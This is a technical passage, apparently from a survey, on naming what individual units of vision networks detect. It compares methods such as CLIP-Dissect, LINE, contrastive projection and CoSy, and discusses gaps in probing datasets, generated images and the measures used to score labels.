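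Chance matches depend on how rare the concepts are as well as how many there are. If a concept is unrelated to a unit, the images that contain it are randomly placed in the unit's ranking, and the concept's AUC varies around 0.5. The table gives the AUC that one unrelated concept in the list is expected to exceed by chance in a dataset of tens of thousands of images.

| Images per concept | 1,000 unrelated words | 20,000 unrelated words |
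|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

With five images per concept, the highest-scoring of 20,000 irrelevant words looks like an excellent label by chance. Cutting the list to 1,000 words helps only a little, but dropping every word with fewer than 50 images removes most of the problem. The vocabulary should therefore grow with the probing dataset, or the method should ignore words that few images show. The calculation assumes that each word's images are independent of the others', but related words share images, so a long list does somewhat less harm in practice.

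A longer concept list adds little computing time to CLIP-Dissect, since CLIP processes each word only once. CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes. On the same machine, Network Dissection took more than 4 hours, and compositional explanations, which search for logical formulas, took more than 14 hours.

Methods that test sets of concepts need far more computation, because $n$ words form $2^n$ possible sets, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 words. Canizales and colleagues prune a general list to vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts and still have to limit each search. One of their algorithms considers only sets of up to two concepts, which gives 45,150 sets per image for 300 words and about 200 million for 20,000.

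### Concepts that can be learned and lists that people can read

A concept is of little use in an explanation if a model can't learn to recognise it from the images. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise Broden's concepts, and others to recognise the scene classes that those concepts were meant to explain. They scored both by normalised average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks images with a concept above those without it, and which corrects for some concepts being rarer than others. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes.

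The usual explanation would thus describe a scene using concepts that are harder to recognise than the scene itself. A network seems unlikely to identify a bathroom by first detecting a fitting that a classifier can barely learn to detect. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

This is good advice for a given set of images, but a low score doesn't prove that the concept is difficult. Broden keeps concepts with as few as ten images, which is very little to learn from, and where its labels are missing, a classifier's correct answers count as errors. The median concept falls 92% short of a perfect score, and some of that shortfall therefore comes from the images and their labels. It is worth adding images of a concept and trying again before dropping it as unlearnable. For methods based on CLIP, the corresponding check is whether CLIP can pick out a few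 dozen known examples of the concept.

In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants preferred explanations with no more than 32 concepts, which is much lower than the limit in any of the methods. This preference is consistent with their performance on the recognition task, where they already overlooked many concepts in lists of that length.

The limit applies only to what a reader sees, so a method can still search 20,000 words rather than 32 and show one per unit. To stay within the limit, it can shorten the output after the search by merging synonyms and ranking what remains. Canizales and colleagues' results show how necessary this is even with a small vocabulary. For a ResNet-18 with 300 concepts, one of their searches found an average of about 1,600 minimal sets of concepts per correctly classified car image, and erasing any one of these sets changed the model's answer. That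 is too many sets to read, so they count how many images each set applies to, and find that a few short sets account for most of the images.

Shortening an explanation can remove clutter, but it can also hide what the concepts fail to explain, so the explanation should state how much it leaves out. For a scene class, it could report the share of the classifier's answers that the displayed concepts predict correctly, alongside the share that the full vocabulary predicts correctly. If 32 concepts predict 70% and the full vocabulary predicts 72%, the reader loses almost nothing. The full vocabulary can't predict the other 28%, so showing more of its concepts wouldn't help explain those answers.

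## Adding retrieved and generated images

Coverage counts show which concepts the probing images lack and which units they barely activate. The repair is to add images, in a loop:

1. List the gaps, meaning the concepts that appear in fewer than $k$ images and the units whose activations stay below $\alpha$ times their reference level.
2. Choose a source of images for each gap.
3. Add the images, along with near misses that resemble the concept but lack it.
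4. Measure coverage again and relabel every unit, because new images can also change labels that were right before.

When a probing dataset lacks images of a concept, researchers can type the concept's name into a search engine or an image generator's prompt. They can't do this for a unit that stays inactive across the dataset, because the unit has no name, so they must use its activations to guide the search for images.

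| Source | Needs a word | What it adds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dataset | no | whatever its makers collected | fills a given gap only by luck |
| Text search | yes | real images of a named concept | wrong or untypical images |
| Search by activation | no | real images that activate the unit | no near misses |
| Crops | no | closer views of what is already there | lost context |
| Contrastive images | no | near misses from the existing dataset | the label loses too much meaning |
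| Generated images | yes, but a language model can propose it | pictures of most things with a name | unnatural images |

The second measurement means little if the added images also set the reference levels. Suppose each level is the average of a unit's ten highest activations in a large pool. Adding each unit's ten images would then cover every unit at $\alpha = 1$ and $m = 1$, because the highest of ten numbers is at least their average. The added images should come from another collection, or from a part of the pool not used to set the levels.

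### Merged datasets and image search

Merging existing datasets takes the least work. Adding Broden to ImageNet's validation images hardly changed CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on an ImageNet classifier's output units, but those units already had matching images in the validation set. Any benefit would be in the hidden units, whose correct labels are unknown.

Web collections are large enough to contain many examples of rare concepts. A concept that appears in 1 in 100,000 images should occur about 4,000 times in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. The captions can also supply candidate terms, as they do for FALCON, a labelling method from 2023 that Hoang, Vu and Thai explain in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024).

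Searching by text can return wrong or unrepresentative images. A word like "crane" returns both birds and machines. Captions mention what is notable, so a search for "nose" will favour unusual noses and close-ups over the ordinary noses in millions of portraits. Searches for products probably return many catalogue pictures on white backgrounds, which are weak evidence of how a unit responds to the same object in a cluttered room. ImageNet also began with search engine results, and some wrong images remained even after workers checked them.

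Searching with CLIP instead of captions finds images whose captions omit the concept, but CLIP-Dissect also relies on CLIP, so using it to assign the labels can repeat the search's errors. If CLIP confuses microscopes with telescopes, a search for microscopes returns telescopes, which are then labelled as microscopes. Looking through 50 images for a concept takes a few minutes and catches most of these errors. Fifty images per concept is a reasonable target because CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95% of an ImageNet classifier's output units with only 50 validation images per class.

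For an inactive unit, the best option is usually to run the model over a large pool of images and keep those that activate the unit most. This avoids relying on a search term that may be misleading, and one pass covers all units. At 1,000 images per second, ten million images take just under three hours. The results still need near misses, meaning similar images that activate the unit only weakly, because this method keeps only images with high activation.

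### Crops of strongly activating images

A concept can be in the probing images but too small for a captioning model to mention. Describe-and-Dissect tries to solve this with crops. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, describe the method:

1. Run ImageNet's validation images and Broden through the model, and find the images that most activate the unit.
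2. Crop these images to the regions where the activation is strong, add the crops to the probing dataset, and select the top images again from the enlarged set.
3. Caption each top image with the model BLIP, and have GPT-3.5 Turbo summarise what the captions share in five candidate labels.
4. Generate ten images for each candidate and rank all 50 by the unit's activation.
5. Choose the candidate with the best score, which combines the ranks of its five best images with the similarity between its generated images and the unit's real top images.

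The similarity in step 5 gives only weak protection against candidates whose generated images activate the unit but look nothing like the real ones. With five candidates, the method multiplies the top-ranked candidate's similarity by 4 and the second's by 3, so the second wins only if its similarity is more than a third higher.

In a crowdsourced comparison, people chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best more than twice as often as the strongest competing method's. However, Zaigrajew and colleagues, who developed the search method LINE, strongly criticise its use of cropped images. They argue that crops are often hard to interpret, which leads the captioning model to describe them too broadly, and they question whether cropping helps to analyse units at all.

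Their results support this criticism only in part. These are the averages without the two vision transformers, where the programming error affected Describe-and-Dissect:

| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect ranks last on generated images, but on real photographs its labels predict activations as well as LINE's do. Broad labels are a weakness only if the aim is to find what activates a unit most. The methods also use different language models and search procedures, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference in results is due to the crops.

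### Contrastive images

A *contrastive image* barely activates a unit but resembles an image that does activate it. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, find such images in the probing dataset. For each of the 30 images that most activate a unit, they use CLIP to pick the most similar image among those on which the unit's activation is below its average.

They use the pairs partly to get candidate labels. They show a vision-language model one grid of activating images and one of contrastive images, and ask what is present only in the activating ones. In a test on 200 latents with three labels each, adding the contrastive grid raised the number of distinct labels from 390 to 529.

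To choose among candidates, they extend SemanticLens. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) first removes from each top image's CLIP vector what it shares with its contrastive partner:

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\, \langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

Here $\phi^+$ and $\phi^-$ are the two images' CLIP vectors, scaled to length 1, and $\gamma$ sets how much of the shared component to remove, with $\gamma = 1$ removing all of it. The method then adds up the adjusted vectors, weighted by activation, and picks the word that best matches the sum.

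One sparse autoencoder latent shows the benefit of contrastive images. Nearly all its top images contain a spider, and the other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". Given contrastive images of spiders and insects without webs, CSP labelled it "spider web". Images generated for that label activated the latent strongly, and one of the latent's top five real images shows a web with no spider.

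Bouanani and colleagues compared CSP with three other methods on 200 units from each of four models, using the class names from the full ImageNet as the vocabulary. One was Linear Explanations, Oikarinen and Weng's method of fitting weighted sums of concepts. The table gives averages over the four models. Relative activation is the unit's average activation on images generated for its label, divided by its highest activation on the probing images.

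| Method | Relative activation, generated images | AUC, generated images | Correlation, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP ($\gamma = 1$) | 41% | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Linear Explanations | 37% | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| SemanticLens | 36% | 0.81 | 0.23 |

CSP clearly improves on SemanticLens for generated images but barely does for real ones, where Linear Explanations does best. Adding labels written by the vision-language model raised CSP's relative activation to 44% when the model was given only activating images, and to 45% when it was also given contrastive ones. Most of the improvement therefore comes from having more candidate labels, and about a quarter comes from adding contrastive images.

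Removing too much content can make a correct label wrong. For a latent that responds to elephants, the contrastive images showed other animals in similar landscapes. CSP removed so much of the animal content that it returned "elephant tree", a plant. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it returned "African elephant".

The problem was worse for photographs of skin lesions, where the average similarity between activating and contrastive images was 0.96. At that similarity, full removal leaves only 28% of the vector's length ($\sqrt{1 - 0.96^2}$). With the basic vocabulary, CSP's correlation with the activations was 0.12, versus 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. With added contrastive labels and $\gamma = 0.5$, CSP reached 0.25, the best result in that test.

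Contrastive images can only separate two concepts if some images in the probing dataset show one without the other. If every spider in the dataset were in a web and every web had a spider, the most similar image with low activation would contain neither. A researcher would then have to find or generate images of empty webs and of spiders outside webs, such as on leaves.

Editing can also create near misses. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the labelled object from real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the activations of the units with those labels to almost zero. But the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other parts of the image, and some edited images had a different resolution from the originals, which by itself seemed to lower activations. Removing an unrelated object from the same picture with the same editor is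 a useful control.

### LINE's search loop

Crops and contrastive images both depend on what the probing dataset contains. LINE can go beyond the dataset by generating images and using a unit's responses to them to decide what to generate next.

1. **Start.** Run 50 images of each ImageNet class through the model. Put the five class names with the highest average activation on a list, with five random ones, and score all ten again on generated images so that every score on the list comes from the same kind of picture.
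2. **Propose.** Give the list and its scores to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which returns one new concept of one to three words. The prompt forbids it to repeat its own earlier proposals.
3. **Generate.** Make five images of the concept with Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model. The prompt asks for a realistic photo and varies the camera angle and lighting at random.
4. **Read and score.** Record the unit's average activation on the five images.
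5. **Repeat.** Add the concept to the list and return to step 2, for ten rounds in total.
6. **Summarise.** Ask the language model for one concept that generalises the three best, and score it the same way. The label is the highest-scoring concept on the whole list.

Zaigrajew and colleagues use the average activation as the score because AUC is often already close to 1, and then it can't guide the language model. They publish the full search for the unit whose label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The starting list included "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35).

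| Round | Proposal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

Three of the ten proposals were already on the starting list, so only seven rounds tested anything new. Some low scores may reflect the image generator more than the unit. A "weighted axis" has no clear visual form, and for such abstract prompts the requested angle and lighting often dominated the picture. Five images also give only a rough average. If activations vary between images of one concept with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of about 0.22, so the small differences between "barbell", "weight bar" and "table-based exercise"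 are not meaningful.

When Zaigrajew and colleagues ran 20 rounds, scores rose quickly until about round 5, more slowly until round 15 and hardly at all after that. The standard ten rounds took 6 to 9 minutes per unit, and image generation used 88% of the computing time. At about 410 seconds per unit, the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 would take nearly ten days on one data-centre graphics card, so it makes sense to reserve the search for units that the probing images do not activate.

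LINE's starting list is also worst for these units. If no ImageNet class activates a unit strongly, the ten starting scores are all low and give the language model little information. Captions of the unit's top-activating images from a larger pool would probably be a better starting list.

#### Comparing a concept with its siblings

Hoang and colleagues use generated images to check a label after choosing it. Their method takes the images that most activate a unit, uses CLIP to select a similar group, and arranges them in a grid. GPT-4V, a vision-language model, then names what they have in common.

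For the check, a language model lists *sibling concepts*, which belong to the same broader category as the unit's label. If the label is "golden retriever", a sibling is "Pembroke", another breed of dog. A text-to-image model generates images of the labeled concept and its siblings. The score is the share of concept-sibling image pairs in which the concept's image activates the unit more.

Images of sibling concepts make the check much stricter than random images would. A unit that responds to all dogs would separate golden retrievers from random images almost perfectly but would score about 0.5 against images of other breeds. The same check would be useful for LINE's labels, which tend to be too specific.

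The method has two weaknesses for repairing coverage. It keeps only a group of similar images, which discards evidence that the unit also responds to something else. It also takes the label from the top probing images, so it could still label a microscope unit "kettle" if the dataset has no microscopes. That label might even pass the check if the unit responded slightly more to kettles than to teapots and saucepans, because the score counts only which image activates the unit more, not how strongly. Comparing the activations with the reference level would show that they are weak.

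### Activation maximisation

*Activation maximisation*, the technique that produces optimised images, needs no starting list. DiffExplainer and DEXTER, both from 2025, adjust the text prompt of an image generator instead of the pixels. To choose each small adjustment, the algorithm must calculate its effect on the activation by tracing back through the model under study and the generator. This takes a lot of memory, and according to Zaigrajew and colleagues it often limits these methods to older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

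Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the methods on units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. DiffExplainer often produced higher activations than LINE, while DEXTER's were lower on average. The researchers attribute DiffExplainer's advantage partly to visual artefacts that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person.

The methods can also produce different words even when they may have found the same thing. For three units linked to the class "seat belt", DEXTER produced "field", "railway" and "park", while LINE produced "car mirror" for all three. Pictures of car mirrors usually show a road and its surroundings, so these units may respond to outdoor scenery. The words alone can't confirm this, and testing it would require pictures of car mirrors indoors and of parks without cars.

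For an inactive unit, activation maximisation is most useful as a guide to finding real images. A researcher can search for real images that resemble the optimised image, much as the trojan-hunting tool SNAFUE does, and use them to label the unit.

### Whether generated images show the right thing

Like search engines, image generators can return pictures of the wrong thing for a word. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examines an existing synthetic copy of ImageNet, made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 by putting each class name into the same short prompt. The pictures for "turnstile" show the band Turnstile instead of a gate. Those for "redbone", a breed of hound, show people, as do those for "ski", which contain no skis.

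Abdel Magid and colleagues found these errors by running an object detector over the generated images and looking for unexpected combinations, in this case dreadlocks with beanies, masks and skis. The same check works for a probing dataset. Putting a definition in the prompt, such as "redbone, a breed of hound with a red coat", should prevent many of these errors. A newer generator may also make fewer.

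Generated images can also introduce spurious correlations of their own. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, about 60% of images of people jogging showed women, while about 80% of images of people running showed men. Nearly every image of "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. If a researcher added such images to cover "jogging", a unit that responds to women could get that label.

Generated images with the right subject may still differ from real ones. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested this for 41 concepts, including "striped", "leather" and "steeple". They generated 200 images per concept with each of three generators and collected 50 to 120 real ones per concept. For each set, they computed a concept vector, here the average activation on the concept's images minus the average on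 other images. They also used CLIP to measure how similar the images within each set were.

| Images | Similarity to the concept vector from real images | Similarity among images of one concept |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 1.1 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Real | – | 0.74 |

The agreement between the vectors is probably weaker than it looks, because both are computed by subtracting the same average. If the averages of the generated, real and other images were all equally far apart, the similarity would already be 0.5. However, vectors from two sources of real images can be even less similar. Ramaswamy and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.087 between concept vectors from ADE20K and Pascal. This comparison is rough because the two studies compute their vectors differently.

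The results also vary a lot between concepts. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the similarity was 0.82 for "guitarist" and 0.28 for "cast iron". An average over all concepts is therefore a poor guide to whether generated images are good enough to fill a particular gap.

Generated images of one concept resemble each other more than real ones do. Fifty generated images meet a minimum of $k = 50$ but offer less variety than 50 photographs, so reports of concept coverage should count the two separately. The prompts may cause some of this similarity, because Astolfi and colleagues used one fixed template for objects and one for textures.

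When Astolfi and colleagues removed a concept from pictures of a class, the concept's measured importance for that class fell by an average of 0.031 with vectors from real images, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. Generated images seem to lack some of what the classifier uses.

Specialised fields may lack a suitable image generator. Bouanani and colleagues had none for skin lesions, so they could test their labels for these only on real images. They also switched to GPT 5.2 to write the labels, because the vision-language models from their other experiments wrote generic, non-medical ones. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect similar problems with medical and satellite images. Archives from the field are a better source of images in these cases. Bouanani and colleagues, for example, used a dataset of roughly 25,000 skin images.

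### Strong responses to unnatural images

Even when a generated image shows the right subject, it can activate a unit more strongly than real images usually do. One unit of a ResNet-50 has an average activation of 3.77 on generated images of geysers, but its activation exceeds 2.23 on only 1% of ImageNet images. The generated geysers probably fill the frame under dramatic light, with nothing else in the picture. The average shows that the unit can respond strongly to geysers, but not that geysers cause most of its activity on ordinary photographs.

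Searching for the highest score makes the problem worse, because the more concepts a search tries, the more likely it is to find one whose pictures happen to contain something that activates the unit. For one DINOv3 unit, LINE produced the label "longhorned vehicle", with an AUC of 0.95, while the other methods produced "elk" (0.76) and "antelope" (0.78). No photograph shows a longhorned vehicle, so the label can't describe what the unit does on real images, although it might be a clue that horns matter.

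A model's training also does not guarantee how its units will respond to images unlike those it was trained on. An image generator can leave artefacts that never occur in photographs, and one such artefact can add to the activations of many units at once.

Zaigrajew and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the AUC of LINE's labels on generated images and their correlation on real images. When they used a different generator for LINE's search but kept the original for the test, the average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, while the correlation on real images stayed almost the same (0.047 and 0.046). So a small part of LINE's score on generated images came from using the same generator for the search and the test.

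Generated images are therefore best used to suggest a concept, which real images then confirm. If nobody can find real images of the concept, researchers should mark the label as based only on generated images.

### A microscope unit labelled "kettle"

Unit C from the unit coverage example has a reference level of 5, a highest activation of 1 on the probing images, and the label "kettle". With $\alpha = 0.8$, an image must reach an activation of 4 to count. All these numbers are invented.

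The researcher first looks at the ten pool images that set the reference level. They show microscopes on laboratory benches, often with someone in a white coat. The unit could respond to the microscope, the bench or the coat, so the researcher searches a separate collection for images of each one alone and of things that look like microscopes. A few generated images provide a quick first test.

| Images | Source | Average activation | Share of reference level |
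|---|---|---|---|
| Kettles | probing dataset | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Microscopes | generated | 5.9 | 1.18 |
| Microscopes on laboratory benches | search | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| Microscopes in other places | search | 4.2 | 0.84 |
| Benches without microscopes | search | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| People in white coats | search | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Telescopes and cameras on tripods | search | 1.6 | 0.32 |

The generated images of microscopes activate the unit most, but the real images show that it detects microscopes. It responds to them almost as strongly outside laboratories, and only weakly to benches, coats and similar-looking instruments. The researcher adds 50 of the real microscope images and 50 of the near misses to the probing dataset, and keeps the rest to test the label later.

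Suppose 38 of the added microscopes reach an activation of 4. The unit then counts as covered for any minimum up to 38, and coverage of the four example units rises from 50% to 75%. The unit's 100 top images now include 50 microscopes, so CLIP-Dissect will probably return "microscope" if it is run again with that word in its vocabulary. Without that word, it might return "telescope".

Unit D, with a reference level of 10 and a highest activation of 4, may be harder. Suppose its top pool images have nothing obvious in common and ten rounds of generated images never raise its activation above 5. The researcher should then leave it unlabelled and report it as unreached, with its ratio of 0.40.

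## Testing a label on new images

The researcher replaced "kettle" with "microscope" only after trying the unit on images from outside the probing dataset. A test on the probing images could not have revealed the error, because it would have used images with the same gap as those used for labelling.

Suppose a unit returns 1 for any image with a red object and 0 for any other. The probing dataset has 10,000 images, and the only red objects in it are 20 fire engines. A labelling method will choose "fire engine", and every measure will give that label a perfect score. Testing the label on a held-out half of the images won't reveal the mistake, because the only red objects in that half are also fire engines. In a second dataset, also of 10,000 images, 300 images show red objects, and 20 of those show fire engines.

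| Label | Dataset | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire engine | first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| fire engine | second | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| red object | second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

IoU and correlation reveal the mistake, but AUC barely changes because it compares the fire engines with all other images, 97% of which contain nothing red. A good test therefore needs images that could prove the label wrong and a measure that gives those images enough weight.

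### CoSy

Finding real images for thousands of labels is slow, so *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from the labels. The test has three steps.

1. **Generate.** Put the label into a prompt that asks for a realistic close-up photo, and make 50 images with Stable Diffusion XL. For scene classifiers, a plain "photo of" works better.
2. **Record.** Run these images and a *control set* of ordinary photographs through the model, and average the unit's activation over positions. The control set is usually the validation set of the model's own training dataset.
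3. **Compare.** Measure how far the activations on the generated images exceed those on the control set.

With $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the control activations and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ for the generated ones, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}[a_i < b_j] \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\bar{b} - \bar{a}}{s_a}$$

where $s_a$ is the standard deviation of the control activations. MAD, the *mean activation difference*, keeps rising after AUC has reached its maximum of 1. The printed AUC formula gives no credit for ties, which matters for sparse autoencoder latents. If a latent returns zero on 90% of both sets, an unrelated label scores about 0.1 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half corrects this.

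To check the test, Kopf and colleagues applied it to 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while randomly chosen class names averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. Repeating the image generation with ten random seeds hardly changed the scores. Scores for the random names varied widely from one another, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If these scores follow a bell curve, roughly one random label in six scores above 0.7. An AUC of 0.7 for a single unit is therefore weak evidence for its label, even though an average of 0.7 over many units would be well above chance.

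### Scores from 2024 and 2026

Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of six networks. The methods chose labels using 50,000 training images, and the validation images served as the control set. These are the average AUCs:

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
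| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so a test that uses AUC may favour it. CLIP-Dissect did better than INVERT on all four convolutional networks when scored by MAD. MILAN's labels include "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can't draw reliably, so its low scores are partly due to the test. Kopf and colleagues reply that a label should be understandable enough to picture.

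Scores were lower in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18. The units there seem to detect simple patterns, but the methods mostly labelled them as more complex things. Generated pictures can't expose this kind of error, since pictures of zebras would also activate the stripe unit that CLIP-Dissect labelled "zebra".

In 2026, Zaigrajew and colleagues used CoSy to compare their search method LINE with three others. The averages below cover 100 units from each of six models. A programming error lowered Describe-and-Dissect's scores on two of the models.

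| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.7 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.7 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.8 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.1 | 0.041 |

The two sets of results differ on how well the older methods work. For the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's AUC was 0.95 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2026, and INVERT's was 0.96 and 0.88. These gaps are about four times larger than their standard errors, so the choice of units can't explain them. The two comparisons probably used different probing images, vocabularies or network weights. Comparing a new method's CoSy score with an older method's published score is therefore of little use unless someone runs both methods in the same set-up.

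### How the control images change the score

Control images that contain the label's concept lower the scores of a correct label. Let $h$ be the MAD against control images without the concept, and suppose that a share $\rho$ of images with the concept joins them. If these activate the unit as strongly as the generated images do, the score becomes approximately

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{h\,(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{1 + \rho(1-\rho)\,h^2}}$$

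Kopf and colleagues measured both versions for output units. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the average MAD was 14.7 without the unit's own class in the control set and 13.1 with it. A class makes up 0.1% of ImageNet's validation images, and for that share the formula predicts 13.3. It also predicts the results for the other three networks to within 0.02, so it is probably safe to use for larger shares:

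| Control images with the concept | MAD | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.7 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 13.3 | 0.9995 |
| 1% | 8.2 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 0.975 |
| 17% | 2.2 | 0.915 |

The last row is the share of ImageNet images that contain faces. Even a perfect face unit with the label "face" would get a MAD of only about 2, so MAD isn't a fair way to compare the labels of rare and common concepts.

Control images that nearly fit a label matter more for judging whether the label is too narrow. If a unit responds equally to all dogs, images of other breeds show that the label "golden retriever" is too narrow. CoSy's usual control set, ImageNet's validation images, hardly shows this. Only 12% of those images are of dogs, so the label still gets an AUC of 0.94.

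The control set can also lack the same concepts as the probing dataset. If neither contains microscopes, a unit that detects microscopes may respond more to kettles than to nearly all control images, which gives the label "kettle" an AUC close to 1. MAD can be high too, because it divides the difference in activation by the spread of the control activations, which is small here.

### The missing-label and extra-label tests

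A measure should give the right label a higher score than a label that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests of the measures. Both start from the list of images containing the concept that best describes a unit.

- The *missing-label test* deletes the concept from a random half of these images, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- The *extra-label test* adds the concept to random other images until the list has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad.

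The score should fall in both tests. Every measure is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a unit's score counts as falling if it drops by more than 0.001. A measure passes if the score falls for over 90% of units in both tests, on real units as well as on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

They also tested the measures on units with known labels, mostly from final layers. They used each measure to score every combination of unit and candidate label, then rated the measure by how well it ranked the correct combinations above the others. A perfect ranking gets 1, and guessing gets about 0.

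| Measure | Score falls with missing labels | Score falls with extra labels | Finding known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| MAD | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Share of top images with the concept | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
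| Correlation on top and random images only | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The percentages are for real units. Only the first five of the 18 measures pass. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

Most failures on the missing-label test come from rare concepts, where deleting half the labels barely changes the AUC. The same deletion still lowers the correlation between the labels and a unit that matches the concept perfectly from 1 to about 0.71. In the simulations, AUC passed the test when the concept appeared in at least 1% of images and failed at 0.1%.

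Most human studies measure the share of top images that show the concept, since raters usually see only the images that activate a unit most. This share never fell in the extra-label test. A dog unit's top images all show animals, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score, and raters don't see the thousands of images of other animals that leave the unit inactive.

Correlation does best partly because it uses the full range of activations, whereas IoU and F1 need a cut-off between active and inactive. Cosine similarity is nearly as good, but it changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations, while correlation does not. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a measure is good. Computing correlation requires knowing which images in the whole dataset contain the concept, and neither test covers mistakes in that information.

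Tests on generated images can only use measures that fail the missing-label test. CoSy treats every control image as lacking the concept, though some contain it, so its image labels are incomplete. A measure that gives lower scores when image labels are missing would therefore give lower scores to correct unit labels. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining two tests into one F1 score. The first would use generated images to measure how many pictures of the concept activate the unit, and the second would use human raters to judge how many activating images show the concept. The "fire engine" label would score high on the first test and low on the second, because most of the images that activate the unit show other red things.

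### Changing the image generator

Generated images can create another kind of circularity. LINE searches for the label whose generated pictures activate a unit most, and CoSy then scores that label on pictures from the same generator, Stable Diffusion XL. If the generator gives its pictures a certain style and the unit responds to that style, the label benefits in both the search and the scoring.

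Zaigrajew and colleagues used FLUX.1 for LINE's search but a different generator for the CoSy test, and their results suggest that this effect is small. The change lowered LINE's AUC by only 0.02, which left it ahead of the other methods, and hardly affected the correlation on real photographs.

Scoring both sets of labels with both generators would make this clearer. If the FLUX labels scored higher on FLUX images and the original labels scored higher on the original images, the cause would be the match between the labelling and testing generators. If the original labels scored higher on both, they would be the better labels for generated pictures. For a published CoSy score, the easiest precaution is to test with a generator that the labelling method didn't use.

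### Asking people

Correlation needs a decision on whether each image shows the concept, and people are the most obvious source. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid online workers to mark which of 15 images showed a given concept. Each batch of 15 cost $0.06, or $0.004 per image. Three workers for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would therefore cost

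$$50{,}000 \times 3 \times \$0.004 = \$600$$

for a single label of a single unit.

Rating a random sample is cheaper but misses rare concepts. If 50 of the 50,000 images contain the concept, a random 90 images have a 91% chance of including none of them. Correlation, however, is an average over images,

$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i} \tilde{a}_i\, \tilde{c}_i$$

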